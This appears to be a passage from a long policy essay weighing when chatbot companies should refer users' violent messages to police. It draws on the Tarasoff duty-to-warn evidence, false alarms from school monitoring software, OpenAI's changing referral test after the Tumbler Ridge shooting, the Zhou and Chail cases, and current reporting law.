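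Laws that required a warning were associated with about four extra killings per million people a year. The estimate grew by around seven percentage points when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws matter mostly when a patient has a particular victim in mind. Laws that only allowed a warning had no clear effect, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out harm.

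Edwards checked whether the laws only reflected general trends in crime. The laws explained almost none of the variation in manslaughter. Of 30 estimates for car theft, larceny and robbery, three were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance. Homicides also didn't rise in the two years before a law passed.

These checks are good, but the result is surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share was similar, the laws would have had to increase killings by such people by about half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. That is possible, but the study has no data on who sought treatment or what patients told their therapists.

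The estimate has also changed. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post, reproduced the abstract of an early draft in which the figure was almost twice as high. Economists have since become warier of this kind of comparison because it partly uses states that already have a law as the benchmark for states that adopt one later. If a law's effect changes over time, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) showed that this problem may have inflated earlier estimates for laws that delay gun purchases. Nobody seems to have redone the duty-to-warn study with the newer methods, or replicated it at all.

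A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws but no effect among adults. If the laws had driven many adult patients away from treatment, we might expect more adult suicides too.

The homicide study is therefore a reason to take seriously the risk that fear of being reported discourages disclosure, but it can't show whether the same harm would follow with chatbots. It measured the loss of treatment from trained people, and a companion chatbot offers something less useful and sometimes harmful. People may also fear a therapist's report more than a chatbot's, because the therapist knows their name and will probably explain the reporting rule in person.

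### False alarms in schools

American schools have tried mass monitoring for years, and thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. For an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

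The share of alerts that pointed to a future attacker was surely far smaller than the remaining third, for the same reason as in the screening example above. Gaggle also looks for self-harm, nudity and other problems as well as violence. School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nobody knows what would have happened without it, so nobody can check how many of those pupils were in danger or would have got help anyway.

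The evidence from schools also bears on whether monitoring silences people. Florida education lawyer Shahar Pasch told Lurye that students often do not realise they are under constant surveillance. If so, they keep writing freely, and the software catches their jokes along with any real threats.

### What a mistaken report can do

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting online with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her family said that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at another school. Tennessee law required schools to report any threat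 of mass violence to police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment".

A report can also end in detention without any crime. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in danger. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. A user who fears being locked up has a strong reason not to mention suicide next time.

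For adults, the most dangerous outcome is armed officers arriving unexpectedly at a home. Christakis cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, alongside the shootings in Florida and British Columbia, to show what is at stake when companies decide whether to refer a chat. Futurism raised the risk of "swatting", in which someone makes threats in an enemy's name so that police will raid the enemy's home. It is easy to open a chatbot account in another person's name, so a company would need to check who is writing before it gives the police an address.

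Mistakes are likely to harm people with mental illness more than others. Their illness may lead them to write about violent thoughts, and officers who visit them may misread their behavior. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2024, about a fifth of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness, and police killed Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Those figures cover encounters of every kind, not just visits prompted by a report. Official records can also place many people under suspicion. After New York widened its reporting rules for mental health professionals, about 75,000 people ended up in a database meant to keep guns from dangerous patients, according to a commentary by psychiatrists in MDedge.

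Monitoring can hurt people even when the police aren't involved. According to Newsday, records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, include at least six students who may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay, transgender or uncertain of their gender. Reporters could read what the students wrote because the district had accidentally sent them links to screenshots from Gaggle, the monitoring software. Pique Newsmagazine's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* adds that the files were not password-protected.

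### When lives are at stake

The obvious objection to these privacy concerns is that a killing can't be undone, while a company can apologise for a false alarm. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it, but had not told the police. Compared with those deaths, the worry that monitoring discourages people from disclosing violent thoughts can seem academic.

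There is some evidence that acting on warnings saves lives. Florida's "red flag" law lets police temporarily remove guns from people who pose a danger. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Red Flag Laws May Reduce the Growing Burden of Firearm Homicides* links the law to an 11% reduction in firearm homicides from 2019 to 2021. Florida's rate rose from 4.51 per 100,000 people in 2017 to 5.28 in 2021, but the rate in similar states without such a law rose from 4.50 to 6.85, according to Psychiatric News' *Florida's Red Flag Gun Law Results in Decrease in Expected Homicide Rate* (2024). Florida raised the minimum age for buying rifles at the same time, so the red flag law may not explain the whole difference. The law also removes a weapon, which a chatbot company can't do by passing on a message.

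The reply is strongest when a user has named a victim and says he is on his way, because there is little time left for talk to work and the threat is much more likely than usual to be real. It is a weaker defence of reporting vague anger, because most of the people police met would be harmless and the user still has time to change his mind. Warning the victim is not always the safest option. *No duty to warn in California* (2014), an article on psychiatry and law, explains that Californian therapists can protect the victim in other ways if they think a warning would make the patient more dangerous.

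### What civil-liberties groups and regulators want

Since Tumbler Ridge, much of this argument has taken place in Canada, where the government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026 to regulate social media and chatbots. According to The Star's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* (2026), Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said privacy had to be balanced against regulation and noted that the bill leaves out private messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Critics ask why a private chat with a machine should get less protection than messages on those apps.

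Civil-liberties groups mostly object to how vague the new duties are. In the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *CCLA warns against risks to freedom of expression and privacy*, the group's director, Howard Sapers, warns that broad obligations will tempt companies to "over-comply" in ways that harm users. The group wants the bill to prohibit measures that unreasonably limit privacy or expression. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that heavy penalties will push companies to send false positives to police, who might then see messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. This fear is reasonable, because a company that faces a fine for missing an attacker but none for reporting an innocent person will report too many people.

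The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that compulsory monitoring and reporting can't be the whole response, and wants regulators to look at how companies design chatbots. A better-designed chatbot would help dissuade users from violence, but it would not warn anyone about a user who ignores it.

Privacy regulators have been less hostile to reporting than the campaigners. Dufresne (2026) found in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* that OpenAI's original training of ChatGPT had broken Canadian privacy law. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, when reporters raised Tumbler Ridge, he called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities a separate and important question and said that Parliament might change the law.

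Harvey's office in British Columbia is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its conversations with Van Rootselaar, including whether its replies could have influenced her. The office ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The privacy regulator may therefore learn more about the chatbot's part in the shooting than anyone else has.

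*Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes it as an open question whether the US Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, protects chatbot conversations. Under a policy framework described in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, companies would publish and follow a policy on violent threats, and a human would review any referral, but companies would have no general duty to monitor.

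### Ways to limit the cost

Companies could keep less data about users. According to Christakis, reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for seven years. A company could delete a flag soon after a reviewer dismisses it, and keep other warning notes only for a fixed period. This would make slow escalation harder to detect, but the unprotected Gaggle files show that records of personal crises can be left exposed.

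Telling users about monitoring is harder to get right. According to CKOM, OpenAI has agreed to tell Canadians that staff may review their chats and to advise them not to share sensitive information. That advice makes little sense on a companion app, where people come to discuss sensitive things. A more useful notice would state when a person may read a conversation and what would lead the company to call the police. Such a notice might discourage some users from speaking openly, but hiding the monitoring works only until users find out, and then they have good reason to distrust the company's other promises.

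Independent audits could test whether the system works. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends them for chatbots in general. Outsiders still have little data to judge the system by. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports about child exploitation, but doesn't say how many referrals the company itself made over violence. An auditor could take a random sample of referred and dismissed cases, have outside assessors judge them without knowing the company's decision, and ask the police what they found. The same sample could show whether the system flags some groups of users more often than others.

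Appeals work well for closed accounts, and OpenAI already allows them. But an appeal can't come before an urgent referral to the police, because telling the user would warn a real attacker. The company could tell the user afterwards, once the police agree that it is safe, and let him explain what he meant. If the referral was a mistake, the company should delete the flag and send the police a correction. That wouldn't undo a police visit, but it might keep the mistake from counting against him the next time he writes something angry.

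## When a company should tell the police

A company can avoid most mistaken referrals by calling the police only when an attack seems likely and imminent. OpenAI had roughly that rule in June 2025, when it closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI now applies a looser rule, and its critics and defenders disagree about how loose such a rule should be.

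### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for what the company later called "furtherance of violent activities". The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the account did not meet the threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

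Eight months later Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then went to the nearby school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 or 13 and then shot herself. According to AP (2026), OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once they learned of the shooting, when their information could only help the investigation.

After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account following the ban. The ban had not stopped her from using the chatbot, and the employees who had worried about her in June no longer knew what she was writing.

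The leaders were probably right under the rule they had. An attack eight months away is not imminent, and OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. Outsiders can't check that claim because OpenAI has not published the messages. A few days of writing about shootings could be planning, fiction or a teenager expressing misery.

The best argument for telling the police in June is that they knew things OpenAI didn't. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with police, and the RCMP said officers had once taken guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. An officer who also had the chats would have seen a troubled teenager, possibly with access to guns, writing about gun violence, which is much more alarming than the police history or the chats alone.

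A referral might not have saved anyone. The police had already dealt with her, and another visit might not have given them grounds for an arrest. But a visit might have led them to check again for guns, and without a referral they had no chance to decide whether to act.

In a letter to the town in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was deeply sorry that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient.

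### How OpenAI's test changed

OpenAI has given at least three descriptions of its test for referring a user to the police. The evidence required has changed more than the wording.

| When | The test as OpenAI described it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A human reviewer finds an imminent threat to others and may report it | Not stated |
| February 2026, explaining the decision of June 2025 | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Signs of credible or imminent planning |
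| April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Signs of risk, even if the user never states a target, means or time |

The first version, which Gizmodo summarised, let the reviewer decide whether to report. In April OpenAI wrote that it does notify police when a case meets the test, which is closer to a promise. OpenAI may have left out the words "serious physical" in April through loose drafting, since the rest of that document is about shootings, bombings and other violence.

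The main change is that a reviewer may now infer danger from a pattern of behavior, even if the user never spells out a plan. Previously, the man who complained about his former manager, bought a knife and gave up his dog might have stayed below the threshold because he never said when he would act.

In late February OpenAI told the Canadian government that under its revised rules it would have referred the account it banned in June to the police. This is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because everyone at the company knew by then what the user had done. A fairer test would be to mix her file with those of similar users who never hurt anyone, give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case, and count the referrals. If the reviewers referred her and nearly everyone else, catching her under the revised rules would mean referring a great many harmless people too.

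OpenAI's statement is also hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which is still in the test. If messages from June 2025 would now qualify, the test covers an attack that was eight months away. Either reviewers now read "imminent" very loosely, or they treat a user as an imminent danger whenever they can't rule out that he will act soon. Both readings are defensible, but users would not guess either one from the published rule.

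### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. The company announced the figure on 30 October with almost no detail. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists the missing details, including the countries and agencies involved, how many cases concerned a particular victim, how many led to arrests, and figures for earlier quarters.

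The company said that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a farmer in Brazil and the other about a stalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently that of Darren Zhou. If the published dates are right, both men were in custody before the end of June, so neither case can be one of the 200, and the public knows nothing about how any of those ended.

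OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and an update every six months. It will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful figures would be the time between the first flag and the call to police, how often police found a real danger, and how many users attacked someone after reviewers had decided against a referral. Companies will be reluctant to publish the last figure, but it is the only one of the three that would reveal another case like Tumbler Ridge.

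Government requests for users' data are a separate matter, though news stories sometimes run them together with referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and OpenAI's earlier report on such requests give these totals:

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | Of these, OpenAI disclosed data in | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, not the chats | 224 | 146 | 620 |
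| Content of chats | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests rose quickly between the two periods, but the increase doesn't show whether OpenAI is getting better at spotting danger. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI discloses data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). An officer's claim that there is an emergency is evidently not enough, since OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025.

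The terminology adds to the confusion. The sheriff's office in the Zhou case called OpenAI's tip an "emergency disclosure", which sounds like an answer to an emergency request, although OpenAI had sent the tip unprompted.

### What police did with the tips

Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his ex-girlfriend's interests, the places she went and his jealousy of other men, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today. His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. He wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," according to court documents quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, on the conservative site The Daily Wire. He also described lying in wait at her gym. By May he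 was also threatening her family.

That month OpenAI gave two months of his messages to the FBI, which passed them to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. Officers went to check that the woman was safe. The woman, who was 21, told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. She had kept screenshots of abusive messages from a series of anonymous numbers. Colton (2026) reports in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* that detectives compared these with the chats and found details that only Zhou was likely to know.

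Deputies arrested Zhou in May. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device, charges that could have brought 25 years in prison. The judge gave him eight years' probation, with a GPS ankle monitor for the first two. Zhou may not own weapons or contact the woman, and must complete a programme for abusive partners and a mental health evaluation. The judge withheld adjudication, a Florida procedure that leaves him without a felony conviction. The judge said he had accepted the deal only because the woman agreed to it.

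This referral was about as good as one can be, because the police had someone to protect, evidence outside the chat and crimes that Zhou had already committed. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. His lawyer said that he owned no guns and was not violent, although Zhou had told ChatGPT about specific weapons he had bought. If the lawyer is right, some of what Zhou told the chatbot was false, but he was still stalking a frightened woman, and that alone justified the referral.

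The case does little to support the looser test, because Zhou stated a target, a method and a deadline, so OpenAI's old rule would have covered him too. The delay is more troubling. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post article by Waldvogel and De Vynck, describes a police affidavit according to which he had told the chatbot of his plans repeatedly since March. The accounts don't date each message, so the first clearly dangerous one may have come late. But if a company takes two months to notice such messages, a user who plans to act by the end of the month may do so first.

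The Brazilian case is harder to judge. Police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had reported the conversations to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but the farmer may instead have been jailed over a fantasy he would never have acted on.

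His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The logs in the Zhou case lacked the chatbot's replies too. A deputy who read them still found rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", and Zhou's own words seem to have left little doubt.

In other cases, omitting the chatbot's replies could change the meaning of the user's messages. A user who writes "yes, tonight" may be agreeing to a murder or to the next scene of a story, and on a companion app the character often supplies the plot. The replies would also show whether the chatbot had encouraged him. A company facing lawsuits over its chatbot's answers has an interest in withholding them, so police should routinely ask for them.

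The press also reported two referrals to the police by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in autumn 2026. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to disclose a user's data when it judges this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. The policy permits a referral in any case OpenAI would refer, and in many less serious ones, but doesn't require one.

### The case for a lower threshold

People who want companies to refer more users to the police point out that many attackers show warning signs long before an attack is close, and that a strict test for referral misses these signs. Companies should refer more cases than they do if police can act on vaguer tips, early contact prevents violence, and the harm from mistaken referrals is tolerable.

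The Florida and Brazilian cases show that police can act on a chatbot company's tip, even one that reaches them through another country's agency. But both tips were unusually specific. An officer who receives a few pages of violent writing, with no victim and no date, has much less information to act on. In most places the officer can visit the person, talk to the family and check for registered guns, but usually can't arrest someone for what they told a chatbot. Canadian courts can also order guns removed from someone who poses a danger, without a criminal charge.

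Tips also get lost. In January 2018 a caller who knew Nikolas Cruz warned the FBI that he had guns, wanted to kill people and might shoot up a school. The FBI never passed the warning to its Miami office, and about five weeks later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. If chatbot companies sent the FBI thousands of vague warnings, clear ones like this would be easier to miss. Two hundred reports a quarter is not a great burden, but the number could become one if several companies used a much lower threshold for reporting.

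Whether early police contact prevents violence depends on what the officers do. In April 2014 sheriff's deputies visited Elliot Rodger in Isla Vista, California, after his family became worried about him. They found him polite and left without searching his room, where he had guns. About three weeks later he killed six people. A brief visit like this can even do harm if it reassures a worried family or makes the man more careful.

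Specialists seem to do better. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, set up in 2006, has police officers and mental health staff work together on cases of people with an obsessive interest in the royal family or politicians. It often gets them psychiatric treatment instead of charging them. David James and Frank Farnham, psychiatrists who worked with the centre, found that people committed fewer worrying acts and had fewer contacts with police after it stepped in than before. The study had no untreated comparison group, and people tend to come to the centre's attention at their worst, so some would have calmed down anyway. Even so, a nurse and a detective who can arrange treatment can do more than a patrol officer checking an address.

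Whether the cost of mistakes is bearable can be put as a sum. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone, *s* the chance that the police stop him if they are told, *H* the harm of an attack, and *C* the harm a referral does to someone who would never have attacked. A referral does more good than harm if:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the police stop half the attackers they hear about, and an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit from two tactful officers. The company should then refer any user with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of attacking. If a mistaken referral instead means weeks in a cell, an attack may be only 50 times as bad as the mistake, and the company should refer only users whose chance of attacking exceeds about 1 in 26. In the screening example, a user whom both the software and a reviewer had flagged had about a 1 in 125 chance of being a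 future attacker, so the company should refer him if a mistake would lead only to a visit, but not if it would lead to weeks in a cell.

These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them. The calculation also leaves out users who stop confiding in chatbots because they fear being reported to the police. But it shows that the right threshold for a company depends on how the police will treat the person, a point that arguments about thresholds tend to skip. A company that knows a specialist team will handle its tips can send more of them than one whose tips may bring armed officers to the door. OpenAI could therefore reasonably set different thresholds for different countries.

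On balance, a company should refer users at a lower threshold than OpenAI's old one, but it should not refer everyone who has violent thoughts. The main problem is the word "imminent". Whether a threat is credible should decide if the company makes a referral, and whether it is imminent should decide only how quickly the company calls and whom. If a man says he is on his way to his manager's office with a knife, the company should phone the emergency services near him at once. If he has a named victim and a weapon but no date, it should refer him to a threat-assessment team during working hours, with the whole conversation attached. This rule might not have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI reported no credible planning in June 2025. Perhaps no workable rule would have identified the threat from the messages alone.

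When a company bans someone over violence but decides against telling the police, it could keep the file open and review it again after a few weeks, or as soon as the same person appears under a new account. OpenAI says it now tries to detect and stop new accounts opened by people it has banned. Blocking these accounts is sensible, but if the person has returned to the same subject after the ban, that is new evidence, and a reviewer should weigh it before the account is closed.

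### What the companion apps commit to

The companion apps have published much less. Replika's privacy policy sets no threshold for staff to call the police on their own initiative. Character.AI's terms of service have reserved a right to tell law enforcement about people who break its rules. Companies include clauses like this mainly to protect themselves. Users can't tell from Character.AI's clause what would lead to a report, and people who are threatened can't rely on it because it doesn't oblige the company to make one.

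Neither position rules out a referral. An American company such as Luka, Replika's maker, can tell the FBI about a threat without any special arrangement. A small app without trained reviewers could hire an outside service to review the few worst cases, as larger companies already use ThroughLine to find helplines. It would also need to know roughly where its users are. A user who gave a false name and a throwaway email address may be impossible to find in time.

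A company that runs a companion app should probably require more evidence than OpenAI does before it refers a user to the police, because so much of what its users write is fiction. But its reviewers would also have more evidence to consider, including months of stored memories and, if the companion had asked the user whether he meant it, his answer. The company could publish a policy as short as one paragraph, with the threshold for a referral, who makes the decision, and a commitment to send the police both the user's messages and the companion's replies.

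### Chail's messages under the old and new tests

No such policy applied to Chail in 2021, but this table shows how a trained reviewer reading his messages each evening might have judged them under OpenAI's rules. The judgements are open to argument, particularly those for 11 and 22 December.

| December 2021 | What the reviewer would have learned that day | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
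| 5th | He calls himself an assassin | Not met | Not met |
| 11th | He is trying to hide his scent, and expects to die achieving his purpose | Not met | Borderline |
| 13th | He asks whether he is mad or delusional | Not met | Borderline |
| 17th | His purpose is to assassinate the Queen | Probably not met | Met |
| 18th–19th | He asks whether Sarai loves him only because of its programming | Probably not met | Met |
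| 22nd | He wants to go after his target earlier than planned | Probably met | Met |
| 24th | He will die tomorrow | Met | Met |

On the 5th there is only one odd word. By the 11th he has described a practical preparation, which is unusual in a fantasy, and he expects to die. A reviewer using the new test could infer a planned attack without knowing who the victim would be. But "assassin" still sounds like a game, and most reviewers would probably have asked for a closer look instead of calling the police. The question about madness two days later is a reason to bring in a mental health expert.

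Chail's messages should be enough to meet the new test from the 17th. By then they include a named target, a preparation and an expectation of death, all within less than two weeks, though the published ones mention neither a weapon nor a date. The lack of a date matters under the old test. OpenAI's leaders looked for credible or imminent planning in June 2025, and a reviewer applying their standard on the 17th could have banned the account without telling the police.

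His question on the 22nd implies that he has a date in mind and wants to bring it forward, so the danger is now close under either test. By the 24th it is unambiguous. The new test would have given the police about eight days' warning, and the old one about three, or one if a cautious reviewer had waited until the 24th.

These dates could change if the unpublished messages mention the crossbow, which would have met the test sooner, or include long stretches of *Star Wars* fantasy, which would have made the whole conversation look like play. The table also assumes that the reviewer connects a remark made on the 11th with one made on the 17th.

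Eight days would have been enough time for British police to act. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which specialises in threats to the royal family, could have sent staff to visit Chail at home. An adult in England could own a crossbow without a licence, so the weapon alone would not have justified an arrest. But with the ladder, the scent spray and the messages about the Queen, officers would have had good grounds to question him, and doctors could have assessed him before Christmas rather than after. At the least, police could have given his photograph to the guards at Windsor.

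Much less was possible with one day's notice. Chail wrote on Christmas Eve that he would die the next day, and he was inside the castle grounds shortly after eight on Christmas morning, just after midnight in San Francisco. A reviewer in California would have had at most a little more than a day to find the right police officer in Britain, and Christmas Eve was a federal holiday in the United States that year.

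## Whether the law imposes a duty to warn

If a reviewer in California had read Chail's messages on Christmas Eve and told no one, Luka would probably not have broken any American law. People in the United States generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's crime or warn the victim, even if a phone call would be enough. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between a prison and its inmates. Several lawsuits against OpenAI now depend on whether a chatbot company has that kind of relationship with its users, and no court appears to have settled the question.

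### The Tarasoff case

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. His doctors told the campus police, orally and in writing, that he needed to be confined. The officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later shot and stabbed her to death.

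Her parents sued the clinicians and the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. An earlier ruling in the same case had described a duty to warn. The 1976 duty is broader, because a therapist might protect someone by warning them, calling the police or taking other steps.

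The duty came from the therapist's special relationship with the patient. The court found no such relationship between Poddar and the police officers who released him, so they had no duty to warn Tarasoff even though they knew about the threat. The ruling only allowed the parents' claim to go ahead, and the case then settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been negligent.

California soon narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Some courts have instead broadened the duty. In 2016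 Washington's Supreme Court extended it to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named as targets.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that have recognised no such duty.

### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

A therapist agrees to treat each patient, whereas a chatbot company accepts almost anyone who signs up and may never learn their real name. Companion apps resemble therapy more than ChatGPT does, since their makers sell emotional support from a character that remembers the user. Replika's maker denies in its terms that the app provides mental health care, but a court could give more weight to how the company advertises it.

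The California court measured a therapist's duty by what a competent therapist would have noticed. Most company reviewers are not clinicians, and even specialists with hospital files often misjudge who will become violent, so it would be hard to say what a reviewer should have noticed in months of ambiguous messages. A reviewer needs much less skill to notice a threat when a user writes, as Darren Zhou did, that he will kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month.

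A company may know more than a therapist in one respect, because it has a record of every word. But it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. According to Lior, Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. A court could treat those flags as warnings to Google or as log entries that nobody read. There is less doubt that OpenAI knew about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, because about a dozen of its employees discussed it.

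The need for an identifiable victim could defeat many claims. If Van Rootselaar threatened nobody in particular in June 2025, a Californian therapist who heard the same things would probably have had no duty to act either. A suit by a woman suing as Jane Doe seems to fit *Tarasoff* best. She alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", but that alone may not have revealed a danger to her.

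A company also has fewer ways to protect a victim. It can't send a user to hospital, and it could hardly find and phone everyone whom users mention only by first name, so in practice its duty would usually be to tell the police. But it controls how the chatbot replies, which is a reason to hold companies responsible for how they design chatbots, whether or not they also have to warn anyone.

The analogy is strongest when a reviewer has read an explicit threat against someone the police could find. It is weak when a user has written about violence in general or when only a classifier has processed the messages.

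### Arguments for and against a duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes the best case for extending *Tarasoff*. A therapist who warns a victim must break a professional promise of confidentiality. Chatbot companies have made weaker promises, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations. The duty would also let courts ask whether a company with enough warning signs acted reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product and whether it is defective.

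Her point about confidentiality is awkward because she treats the weakness of privacy law as a reason to weaken privacy further. Even with weaker promises of confidentiality, a duty to report could also stop people from confiding, a risk raised by the homicide study described earlier.

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compares chatbot companies with banks and health professionals. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and some health professionals must report dangerous patients. CIPPIC argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk. OpenAI's record partly supports this argument, because the company loosened its test for referrals only after Van Rootselaar had killed eight people.

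Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, thinks the comparison with banks fails. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he argues that a company reading chats has to predict what someone will do from little more than fragments of language. Like the civil-liberties groups, he fears that companies facing penalties would over-report, leaving the police to sort through the reports.

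Diab points out that the police knew much more about Van Rootselaar than OpenAI did, but that is just as much a reason to give them the chats. His argument about numbers is stronger. Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) quotes the cybersecurity law expert Emily Laidlaw, who thinks Canada could pass a reporting law but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

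Under one compromise, companies would report to an independent agency of threat assessors, which would decide what to pass to the police. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations. He prefers voluntary agreements like the one Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, reached with OpenAI in March 2026, which included a direct line to the RCMP. A voluntary agreement can be reached faster than a law can be passed, but it doesn't cover companion apps whose makers haven't signed one.

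### What companies may disclose and what they must

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it provides on threats to other people | Must a chatbot company tell the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | In force | Allows disclosure in an emergency | No |
| Canada's federal privacy law | In force | Allows disclosure in an emergency | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Yes, if it counts as a hosting service |
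| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing; its crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm | No |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Nothing; its crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before a parliamentary committee | Would make chatbots direct the user to human help | Not in the bill as introduced |

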